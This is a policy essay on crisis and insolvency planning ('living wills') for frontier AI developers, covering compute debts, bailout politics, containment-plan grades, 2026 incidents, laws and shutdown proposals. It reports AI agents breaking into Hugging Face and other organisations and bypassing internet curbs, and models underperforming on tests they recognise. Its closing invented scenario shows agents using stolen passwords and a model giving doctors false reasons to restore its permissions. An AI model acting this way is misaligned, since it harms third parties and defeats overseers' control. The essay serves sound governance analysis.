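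Planning ahead for insolvency still makes sense despite these differences. A developer probably has more time than a bank, because it has no depositors who can withdraw its funding in a day. But its customers can switch to another model, its engineers can leave, and its weights lose value whenever a competitor releases something better, so it cannot wait years for a court to resolve its insolvency. Besides the losses and services that a bank's living will covers, a developer's plan would have to cover who guards the weights, who may buy them, and which safety duties transfer with them.

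### How much the developers owe

Anthropic's finances are the best documented, because it published a prospectus on 26 October 2026 and sold shares to the public in November. Reuters had already seen a confidential draft, in which the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade on computing infrastructure from six partners.

| Partner | Amount, $ billion | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | 161.2 | Largely non-cancellable |
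| Google | 111.1 | Anthropic pays any shortfall, until July 2033 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | Similar, until April 2036 |
| xAI | Up to 84.5 | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | Non-cancellable unless Microsoft breaks the contract |
| AMD | More than 20 | Expected value of the computing capacity |

The amounts for Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to about $414 billion. This matches Reuters' report that about 80 percent of Anthropic's total is either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

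Later estimates are higher. Anthropic redacted the total in the public prospectus, but the news site MarketWatch put it at up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that this figure mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. Tom's Hardware estimated roughly $800 billion, and calculated that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the equipment. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $67 billion a year at that pace, so revenue would have to grow by about half to cover those five deals alone.

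Anthropic is not close to failing. It had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, and it made a small operating profit in the second quarter, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year is misleading, because $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of notes that investors can swap for shares, and similar instruments, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) explains. The notes gained value mainly because the company became more valuable.

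Anthropic's cash and investments would cover a little under a third of the $414 billion, but the payments are due over many years. In this respect, an insolvent developer would be more like an airline with too many leased aircraft than a bank facing a run. Airlines have often kept flying in Chapter 11 while they renegotiated their leases.

The losses could still spread, because other companies borrow to build data centres that they expect developers to pay for. The European Central Bank (ECB) estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of AI commitments off their balance sheets at the end of June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). That is well above their on-balance-sheet debt, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. The estimate should not be added to Anthropic's commitments,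 because a developer's promise to a cloud company and the cloud company's promise to a landlord may concern the same data centre. If the developer rejects its contract in bankruptcy, the cloud company still has to pay the landlord.

Realtid adds that much of the debt will outlast the chips it pays for. Some of the demand for those chips may depend on the sellers' own money. In *Vujcic*, Bentzien reported that the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, described chipmakers and cloud providers investing in AI developers that commit to buying their products in return.

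Eurozone banks have lent fairly little directly to companies in the AI supply chain. By June they had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies, which had not yet drawn €11 billion of it, according to UA.News' *ECB warns borrowing boom for AI infrastructure poses risks to euro area*. The ECB says in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that a fall in the value of AI investments would not hit banks hard directly but could reach them through investment funds and other non-banks. It considers the safeguards in parts of the non-bank sector "less developed", according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

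Official concern has grown during the year. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, said the risks to financial stability appeared moderate. By November the ECB was comparing the rapid move into debt with the dotcom and subprime bubbles, though it did not call AI a bubble. These warnings concern the whole industry's borrowing and do not show that one developer's failure would cause a financial crisis, but they make it more urgent to find out who would bear the losses if one failed.

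### The promise not to bail them out

On 29 October 2026, Maxine Waters, Greg Casar and 11 other House Democrats introduced a resolution against rescuing AI companies. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, it would have Congress refuse "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies and financial institutions facing collapse because of trouble in the AI market. Congress would instead help the Americans who were harmed. Townhall (2026) reported that the resolution also urges the government to rule out emergency loans, capital injections and large payoffs for departing executives. In late November, Townhall added that Senator Adam Schiff planned to introduce a similar resolution.

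The House resolution is a non-binding statement of opinion. If the House adopted it, members would be on record and investors might count a little less on a rescue, but the Treasury and the Federal Reserve would keep their current powers. The resolution would not give a developer a way to fail without cutting off its customers. In 2008 officials lent to AIG because they thought the alternative was worse, and they might lend to an AI developer for the same reason if hospitals' software stopped working. Schiff argues that no AI company should be too big to fail, but for that to be true, someone would have to plan for the services that would stop when a company failed.

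The House text, read literally, could also rule out spending that few people would call a bailout. If a bankrupt developer could not pay the people who guard its weights, the government might want to pay them for three months while the shareholders lose everything. Dodd-Frank's Orderly Liquidation Fund already allows something similar for financial companies. A promise of no bailouts would be easier to keep if it let the government pay the guards but not rescue the shareholders.

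### When the model is the danger

Money matters less when a solvent developer's model threatens serious harm. Mehta, who proposes bank-style rules for AI developers, is mainly concerned with this danger. His version of a living will is a plan for retiring a dangerous model or shutting it down in an emergency. He also lists four ways in which the comparison with banking fails.

One difference is that AI risk has no balance sheet to audit. An auditor who doubts a bank's capital figure can check its loans and deposits, but no similar calculation connects what a model can do with how well its developer controls it. Bank figures are also partly guesswork, as Citigroup's estimates showed, but Mehta cites evidence that some AI models underperform on tests they recognise, whereas a bank's loans do not change when an auditor checks them.

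This difference rules out numerical triggers like those a bank's directors use to decide when to file for bankruptcy, unless somebody finds a reliable substitute. Mehta suggests estimated safety scores. A developer can also decide in advance how to respond to observable events, such as an outsider gaining access to the weights or a model breaking out of its test environment.

Mehta also notes that no market continuously prices the risk that an AI developer poses. A bank's falling share price or rising borrowing costs can alert regulators to trouble. Anthropic now has listed shares and traded bonds, but their prices reflect what investors expect to gain or lose. thezvi remarks that the stock and the bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. Prices are also a poor guide to less extreme harms that fall mostly on people who own neither.

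A developer can write a crisis plan without a market price to warn it of trouble, but it needs some other signal. One candidate is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. The lack of a price also strengthens the case for compulsory planning, because investors will not push a developer to prepare for harm that other people would suffer.

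The third difference is speed. Bank lending booms build up over years, while Mehta puts AI capability cycles at weeks to quarters. A developer that filed a plan every two years, as the largest American banks do, could replace its main model several times between filings. A developer may even have a new and more dangerous model before an official finishes reviewing the plan for the old one. Banks can also collapse quickly, but even SVB spent months on a watch list first.

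Speed therefore makes early planning more urgent. It also means that a plan should be short enough to update with each major model, and that most of it should work for any model, much as the FDIC's bridge bank templates work for any large bank.

The last difference Mehta lists is that AI has no lender of last resort. In a panic, a central bank can lend to sound banks until depositors calm down. If a model is spreading across computers that its developer does not control, money will not bring it back. Mehta concludes that safeguards put in place beforehand matter more for AI than for banking. This is the strongest reason on his list to plan early, but he overstates it when he says that no equivalent tool exists once a model spreads. Defenders may still be able to shut down some of the computers it runs on. And if the developer's only problem is a lack of cash, a government loan would work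 as well as it does for a bank.

Shutting down a dangerous model also cuts off the people who depend on it, so a hospital that uses it needs a replacement. But Mehta warns that a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere, and developers often share cloud providers, training data and software tools. The replacement could have the same weakness, just as rising interest rates lower the value of every bank's bonds at once.

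Mehta anticipates the objection that ratios and buffers would only make AI regulation look rigorous and so give false assurance. He answers that he is borrowing the purpose of the banking rules, and that trial exercises would show whether his measurements work. This is a reasonable research plan, but officials might start to rely on the numbers before the trials finish. The objection is weaker against a shutdown plan, because staff can practise cutting off a model's access without first agreeing on a score for how dangerous it is.

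### Copies of the weights

Once the FDIC has closed a bank and sold its loans, the bank cannot lose any more money. But an AI developer's weights are computer files, and a thief who copies them can keep using them after the company has closed. The thief would need enough computing power to run the model, so compute providers may have a role in responding. A bankruptcy judge cannot recover a copy that nobody can find. Because no plan that starts after a theft can undo it, the developer has to know beforehand how many copies exist, where they are and who has access to them.

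Some advice that makes sense for ordinary software would make it harder to secure a dangerous model when its developer fails. Baker Donelson recommends that customers negotiate for escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the model's weights and releases it to them if the developer becomes insolvent. That would protect a hospital that relies on a modest medical model. But if the model could help attackers break into power companies, escrow would create an extra copy to guard, and several customers could receive it just as the developer collapsed. A plan could instead let one approved operator run the model for all the customers.

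Financial pressure can also discourage a developer from shutting down a dangerous model. An opinion piece on Common Dreams argues that Anthropic's non-cancellable commitments give it a powerful incentive not to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommend one. The piece calls for the company to disclose whether its compute contracts allow a safety pause without penalty. Reuters reported that Anthropic has told investors it must pay Google the difference if it spends less than it promised, which suggests that a pause would save it little on that contract.

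Anthropic could probably afford a short shutdown. Suppose its five largest computing deals are costing it $103 billion a year and it withdraws all its models for four weeks. It would owe about $8 billion for computing power and have no revenue, but it had almost $132 billion in cash and investments in June. A complete shutdown for a year would use up most of that money, even before salaries and other costs. Within weeks, a developer with smaller reserves might have to choose between restarting its models and running out of money. Just as a bank needs capital, a developer might need a cash reserve to cover its costs during a shutdown.

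## What crisis plans do AI developers have now?

A developer that can afford to shut down a dangerous model still has to decide when to do it, who gives the order and what to switch off first. In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in frontier AI development, checked whether Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published plans covering these decisions. Most had neither published a plan nor otherwise shown that they had one, according to Inc. Russia.

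### Guidelight's grades

Under Guidelight's definition, a developer activates its containment plan when it detects a model trying to get around human control. The plan has to specify which permissions the developer would revoke, who could keep working with the model and on what terms, and when the developer must shut the model down completely. The last requirement resembles a bank's governance triggers, which are conditions set in advance for when directors should consider bankruptcy.

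The plan was one of six practices that Guidelight graded. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026) lists several others, such as monitoring what models do inside the company, stopping work when flagged behaviour increases, and having independent experts check the controls.

OpenAI received the highest score for containment, 3 out of 5, largely because it had halted work, including its own development and training, several times after security incidents and had described what it would require before restarting. Guidelight could not identify a formal public plan for future incidents, though. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, with Google and xAI in between. Guidelight noted that Anthropic's August risk report did not mention restricting a model's deployment.

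OpenAI's 3 out of 5 covers only containment, though Assodigitale presents it as the company's overall result. A developer can monitor its models well and still have no published plan for shutting one down. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a broader comparison from a month earlier, ranked Anthropic first. Anthropic received a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

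Guidelight also used only public documents, so a low score does not prove that a developer has no plan. OpenAI told reporters it has a process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending its work or taking it offline, and that it has used this process. Google said the grades did not reflect all its safety measures, but did not say whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one.

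Banks keep most of their living wills confidential too, but regulators read the confidential parts and can demand changes. If Google or Meta has a secret containment plan, its own staff may be the only people who have judged whether it would work.

Developers have a legal reason to keep their crisis plans private or vague. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, told reporters that a company that breaks a very specific public promise could face a lawsuit for deceptive advertising. For example, a developer that promised to take a model offline within an hour of an escape, but took three hours, might be in more legal trouble than a competitor that promised only to "respond appropriately". Letting developers file the details confidentially with a regulator, as banks do, would reduce this problem.

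### Safety policies and promises to pause

Many developers have published a frontier safety policy, which describes the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they would add if those abilities appeared. Sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined them later. Twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

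*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the policies of twelve developers. The median score was about 18 percent, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54 percent. Low scores may be natural in such a young field. The bigger problem for crisis planning is that many promises were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word.

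OpenAI has since written more about incidents in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on critical safety incidents that covers detection, investigation, response and reports to outsiders. Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates the document to 28 May and links it to European obligations that regulators could enforce from August. Guidelight still found no formal containment plan three months later. A company can have a procedure for investigating incidents without having decided which permissions it would revoke or when it would shut a model down.

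Anthropic once made a clearer promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped it in February 2026 when it rewrote its safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Other developers have moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reported that some newer policies make a company's response depend on what its competitors do.

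There is a serious argument for such conditions. If a careful developer stops work alone, a less careful one may build the same model a few months later, and the public may be no safer. This argument is strongest when a developer is deciding whether to train its next model. It is much weaker once a model is breaking into other companies' computers, because stopping that model protects those companies whatever competitors do.

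The condition is also hard to apply quickly. A bank's directors can check the bank's own cash against a trigger, but a developer would have to estimate how far its competitors had got with unreleased models. Developers could avoid this problem by agreeing to pause together. OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had discussed pausing development with companies including Anthropic and Google, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

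### How quickly developers responded in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press reports give the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
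| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |

OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents nine days after it began and four days after the victim announced it. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, gives a different figure of four days in which the models roamed the internet unchecked. That probably refers to how long the agents were active.

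Even an excellent containment plan would have been little use during those nine days, because the developer did not know about the incident. The FDIC had a similar problem with SVB, when it learned only a day in advance that the bank might fail, which was too late to prepare a response.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore learned of the earliest tests at least three months later. These dates do not show how soon Anthropic noticed the problem or warned the victims, which matters more for containment.

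### The pauses

After the July incident, OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code. Its staff then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could safely resume, according to OpenAI's account of the new security measures. Some projects restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

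On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI kept the largest of these runs on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Anthropic similarly stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

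These pauses are evidence that developers will stop valuable work after a serious incident, even without an order from a regulator. But OpenAI improvised much of its response, working out its new security requirements in the weeks after it had stopped. It says that meeting them involved great cost and delays to its research. A list, prepared in advance, of its riskier projects and the conditions for restarting each one might have shortened the delay, just as the FDIC's templates for bridge banks saved time in 2023.

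OpenAI has since adopted at least one rule that resembles a bank's trigger. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, the company halts the process that caused it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work. The rule removes much of the temptation to wait and see, but it cannot help if the monitoring misses the behaviour.

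OpenAI had to pause again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced this pause to an incident on 20 September, which OpenAI made public within five days. The Associated Press tied the pause to incidents over the summer, in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI responded much faster than it had in July if the first account is right, but it may have taken weeks or months to respond if the second is.

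None of this tested the hardest decision, which is whether to leave a dangerous model running or cut off the hospitals that rely on it. Fortune reported that OpenAI paused its research in August but continued working on products for customers.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules cover developers' plans or incident reports, although New York's does not take effect until January 2027. They apply mainly to developers of the most capable models.

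| Rules | Written plan | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Safety framework under the Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation of models in many cases |
| California, SB 53 | Published framework that covers incident response | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety framework | 72 hours | None required |
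| Illinois, SB 315 | Risk mitigation framework | 72 hours | Annual audit of security safeguards |

The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The voluntary Code of Practice explains one way to comply. Developers that sign it must write a safety framework, send it to the European Commission's AI Office, and explain what they would do if a model's risks became unacceptable, including restricting or withdrawing it.

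The Commission does not have to approve this framework before a developer releases a model, but since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, require changes and impose fines. Of the four, the European rules come closest to matching American regulators' power to reject a living will, although the Code does not require a containment plan as detailed as the one Guidelight describes.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers can leave out details that would reveal trade secrets or endanger public safety. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, but no official can reject a framework for being unrealistic. This gives developers another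 reason to write vague frameworks, which are easier to follow.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline. It also sets up an office to oversee developers, but does not require that office to approve their frameworks. Illinois requires an annual third-party audit, according to a brief summary by CPO Magazine. An audit could reveal that a developer has neglected the safeguards it described. It might also show whether a shutdown plan would work, depending on what the auditors are allowed to test.

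All these reporting deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it, so late detection delays the report. If SB 53 had required a report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's 15 days would have started on 20 July and ended on 4 August, 24 days after the attack began. A 72-hour deadline would have ended on 23 July, still 12 days after the attack began. Shorter deadlines would help only a little unless developers also detected incidents sooner.

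It is also unclear whether SB 53 would have required a report. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody may meet neither test, even if it reveals a serious weakness in the developer's controls.

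California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Before training a model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down fully. They would also have had to describe in detail when they would do so, much as Guidelight now recommends. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. Members of Congress have since proposed a federal shutdown requirement.

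California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face breach (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*). The case could make developers more careful, but the state filed it four months after the July attack. Bank regulators, by contrast, review a living will while the bank is still healthy and there is time to correct the plan.

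### Federal guidance and drills

On 16 October, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that happen while developers train or test AI agents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the guidance uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence".

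The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. They exclude actions caused by an attacker who tricks or tampers with the model, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The distinction helps find the cause, but a developer has to plan for both, because damage to a power company's systems is about as serious for the company whether the agent acted alone or a hacker directed it.

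Many of the recommendations belong in a containment plan. Operators should be able to block or terminate an agent quickly, and should have rules for shutting it down if it acts outside its limits or if the monitoring fails. Before restarting it, they should check that the monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should find the remaining risk acceptable.

The agencies also recommend keeping the model weights and records that investigators need, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A shutdown plan therefore has to specify who will guard the weights afterwards, as a bankruptcy plan would.

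The guidance asks developers to tell NIST and the NSA about near-misses as well as incidents. Near-miss reports could fill part of the gap in SB 53, because an agent that gets past a control but harms nobody can still reveal a fault that other developers share. But developers do not have to report near-misses, and a company that California has just sued may be reluctant to disclose them.

Finally, the agencies recommend drills and advise developers to have people and AI systems try to defeat the controls before relying on them. Drills would be particularly useful for the decision that the 2026 pauses did not test. A developer could rehearse withdrawing a model that hospitals use, measure how long it takes to revoke every customer's access, and find out which customers have a replacement.

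## What would a living will for an AI developer contain?

A developer can't rehearse withdrawing a model that hospitals use until it has written down which hospitals use it, what to switch off and who can give the order. A bank records much of the equivalent information in its living will. A developer could borrow the outline, but its plan would have to explain how to keep the model running if the developer becomes insolvent and how to stop the model if it is dangerous.

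Mehta's version of a living will, "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans", takes up only one row in a table. He expects these plans to expose hidden dependencies before a crisis, but he doesn't specify what they should contain. His wider proposal covers only the models that developers run for their own work, so it would not apply to the hospitals. OpenAI and Anthropic have made more detailed suggestions to the state of California.

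### The proposals to California

On 18 September 2026, after that summer's break-ins by AI agents, Governor Newsom told state agencies to recommend new safety rules within two months. He asked them how the state could require an emergency "kill switch", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two companies wrote to him in October.

OpenAI asked in a letter that developers be required to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arose, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*). OpenAI disliked the word "switch" because no single button could stop every AI system. Depending on the problem, a developer might stop training a model, isolate an agent, revoke its access to tools or networks, or suspend a whole service. OpenAI would divide these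 duties among developers, compute providers and the companies that build products on the model, according to what each controls.

Anthropic proposed "circuit breakers", which would contain a problem at the level of one agent, one customer, one deployment (a particular setting in which the model runs) or the entire model. Press accounts differ on whether it would accept a requirement to be able to shut down an entire model. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reported that Anthropic opposes such a requirement and considers targeted measures more effective. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026), Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should be able to stop its models quickly, but warned that full withdrawal makes sense only in extreme situations and that a law covering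 only full withdrawal would give false reassurance. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic objects only to a law that relies on shutting down the whole model.

A plan could use both companies' lists, since OpenAI's covers what a developer can switch off and Anthropic's covers how widely it can do so. For example, revoking internet access for one customer's agents is a much smaller step than revoking it for every customer's.

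Newsom released the agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. It recommends that developers prepare "verified risk-containment protocols", according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that developers would draw up these protocols with their cloud providers, and that independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The state could order a shutdown if a developer failed to act. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature approves them, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

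A bill in the US House would also require developers to have a response procedure ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). The bill was still in committee in early September, The Next Web (2026) reported.

All these proposals concern dangerous models. A full living will would also have to cover insolvency, and most of its parts would do different work in each case:

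| Part of the plan | If the developer runs out of money | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Critical services and what they depend on | Shows what to keep running | Shows who needs a replacement first |
| Triggers and the person who decides | Board files for bankruptcy while enough cash remains | Staff restrict the model after a serious alert or a theft |
| Sequence of restrictions | Little use, though training can stop first | Runs from one agent to the whole model |
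| Custody of the weights | Protects them until a suitable buyer takes over | Prevents further use and preserves evidence |
| Fallback model | Useful if nobody can keep the service open | Essential |
| Reserved money and staff | Pays to serve customers and guard the weights | Covers the bills while revenue stops |
| Notice | Goes to customers, the court and possible buyers | Goes to users, the government and other developers |
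| Conditions for restarting | Little use, but a buyer should accept safety duties | Keep the model off until somebody has fixed and tested it |

### Who depends on the model

The developer would start by listing its critical operations and how long users could do without each one. A hospital might manage for a week without help writing letters but only an hour without a system that checks prescriptions.

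An AI developer may not know about all the critical uses of its model. If a hospital buys prescription software from a company that rents the model, the developer sees only the software company's account. The developer would have to require its business customers to report critical uses, and it would have to keep contact details for the organisations that would suffer most if the model were withdrawn.

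Users can object strongly even to a temporary suspension. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, citing national security. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems. The executives had a commercial interest in getting the models back, and their letter does not measure the damage, but a developer should expect similar pressure during any withdrawal.

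The plan also has to cover the systems and contracts behind each service. If the same login system controls access to both the model and its monitoring software, switching off that system would leave staff unable to see what the model is doing. If a contract promises a hospital uninterrupted service, the developer may hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model for fear of a lawsuit. The developer can separate the systems and add a safety exception to the contract, but both take too long to do during an incident.

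### Who decides, and when

A developer can copy the cash triggers that banks use for insolvency, but the triggers for a dangerous model would be events such as an agent leaving its test environment.

How readily staff should act depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Pausing one research agent for an hour wastes a little computing time, so an engineer can do it on suspicion. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already works roughly like this, with automated alerts that call researchers and security engineers. According to The Next Web, the company wants severe problems to eventually trigger a fully automatic shutdown. That would be faster than waking an engineer, but a mistaken shutdown at a hospital could hurt patients, and an attacker might set off the alarm deliberately.

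A developer could let engineers on duty isolate agents, but leave the decision to withdraw a whole model to one executive with deputies in other time zones. It would help if the executive's bonus did not depend on that model's sales. OpenAI has called on governments to set shared "safety bars" for when and how development should slow or stop. Such bars would make a careful developer less afraid of pausing alone, but somebody still has to define them.

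### Custody of the weights

The plan needs an inventory of the developer's copies of the weights. Investigators need a copy to find out what went wrong in an emergency, and in a bankruptcy the creditors want to sell the weights. Deleting every copy would prevent both, though it may look like the safest choice during the emergency. The developer could instead lock one or two copies in storage that takes two people to open, and delete the rest.

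Someone also has to take custody of the model weights if the company disappears. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That promise would end in a liquidation, when a reliable custodian would matter most. An outsider can use cryptographic checks to confirm that a custodian still holds the right file without seeing its contents, but can't use them to confirm that nobody else has a copy.

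The most serious objection to any shutdown plan is that some copies of the model may be beyond the developer's reach. OpenAI acknowledged in its letter that a developer can't always disable copies of an open-weight model, one whose weights it has published, on other companies' computers. California's report accepts the same limit, according to Al Bayan. For open or stolen weights, a plan can only list whom to warn, which compute providers to ask for help and which likely targets need better defences. A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so it has to consider these risks before release.

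### A fallback model

When a developer withdraws a dangerous model, hospitals could switch to an older model from the same company. The older model could run on the chips the withdrawn one had used, but it may have the same fault if the developer trained both in similar ways. A competitor's model is less likely to share the fault, but the competitor needs enough spare chips to serve the new customers. Software written for one model may also mishandle another's output, so hospitals have to test the replacement beforehand. Hospitals could also use paper procedures, which no fault in a model can disable, but staff who never practise them will be slow.

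Users should also know which model they are getting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic apologised in June 2026 after a backlash over a silent downgrade of Fable 5. A doctor who doesn't know that a weaker model has been substituted may trust it with a task it does badly.

### Money and staff for the wind-down

The two kinds of failure need different reserves. Regulators recommend a six-month reserve for banks' critical services. To match that at its early 2026 rate of spending, Anthropic would need about $2.4 billion for computing power, plus wages, assuming no customer paid.

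A safety shutdown could cost more in much less time, because a solvent developer can't use bankruptcy to reject its compute contracts. The earlier estimate was about $8 billion over four weeks. The developer would need a smaller reserve if its contracts allowed a safety pause at a lower price.

In a bankruptcy, creditors would have a claim on cash in the developer's ordinary accounts. The developer could keep the wind-down money in a separate trust, provided lawyers had established beforehand that a court would respect the arrangement. The plan should also name the employees who guard the weights, monitor the model and answer hospitals' calls. It should include extra pay for them to stay, which the FDIC offered bank employees in 2023.

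### Notice and restarting

California's advisers want to shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Users who will lose access, such as hospitals, may need to hear much sooner so they can prepare. Draft messages and up-to-date contact lists would help with both reporting incidents and notifying users.

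Early notice is riskier in an insolvency, because news of a possible wind-down could drive away the customers whose payments keep the service open. Lehman's managers had a similar fear. A developer could reduce the risk by showing customers in advance that it has the money to keep serving them.

Under California's proposal, officials would use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift a shutdown order once the imminent danger has passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate, according to UA.News. But the danger may have passed only because the model is off, so returning it to hospitals requires a higher standard. The developer should have to identify the cause and show that the fix works, and someone outside the product team should be able to refuse a restart.

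OpenAI came closer to this standard in the summer of 2026. Besides delaying its largest training run, it quarantined the internal research model at the centre of its incident, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. In the same letter, Casar's office asked Anthropic what had happened to the research model in Anthropic's own June incident. A plan with written restart conditions would settle that kind of question in advance.

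### An invented withdrawal, hour by hour

An imaginary developer has a model that checks prescriptions and drafts medical notes at 400 hospitals. The same model runs 2,000 research agents inside the company. The developer has a plan with all the parts described above.

At 2:00 a.m., an alert indicates that a research agent has used a stolen password to enter another company's server. By 2:30 the engineers on duty still can't show that the alert is false, so they isolate the agent. Twenty minutes later they find two more agents doing the same thing. The senior engineer stops all 2,000 research agents and revokes their passwords. The plan lets her do this without waking an executive, because nobody outside the company depends on these agents. The developer loses some unfinished experiments.

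At 3:00 one team starts checking whether any person or agent has copied the weights. The inventory lists 12 copies in five data centres. By 5:00 the team has accounted for 11, but the access records for the twelfth have a one-hour gap. Because of the inventory, the team can focus on that hour instead of searching the whole company. The inventory doesn't show what happened during the gap, so the developer has to warn the compute provider and prepare for a possible theft.

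A second team looks at the hospitals, whose version of the model has the same weights. According to the plan's list of permissions, the model can write to patient records and send prescriptions to pharmacies. At 4:15 the team revokes both permissions everywhere. Doctors can still read the model's suggestions but have to enter everything themselves.

This narrower restriction lasts a little over two hours. At 6:30 testers report that the model sometimes gives doctors false medical reasons for restoring its permissions. Even reading its suggestions is no longer safe, so the testers recommend withdrawing the model completely. The executive named in the plan agrees.

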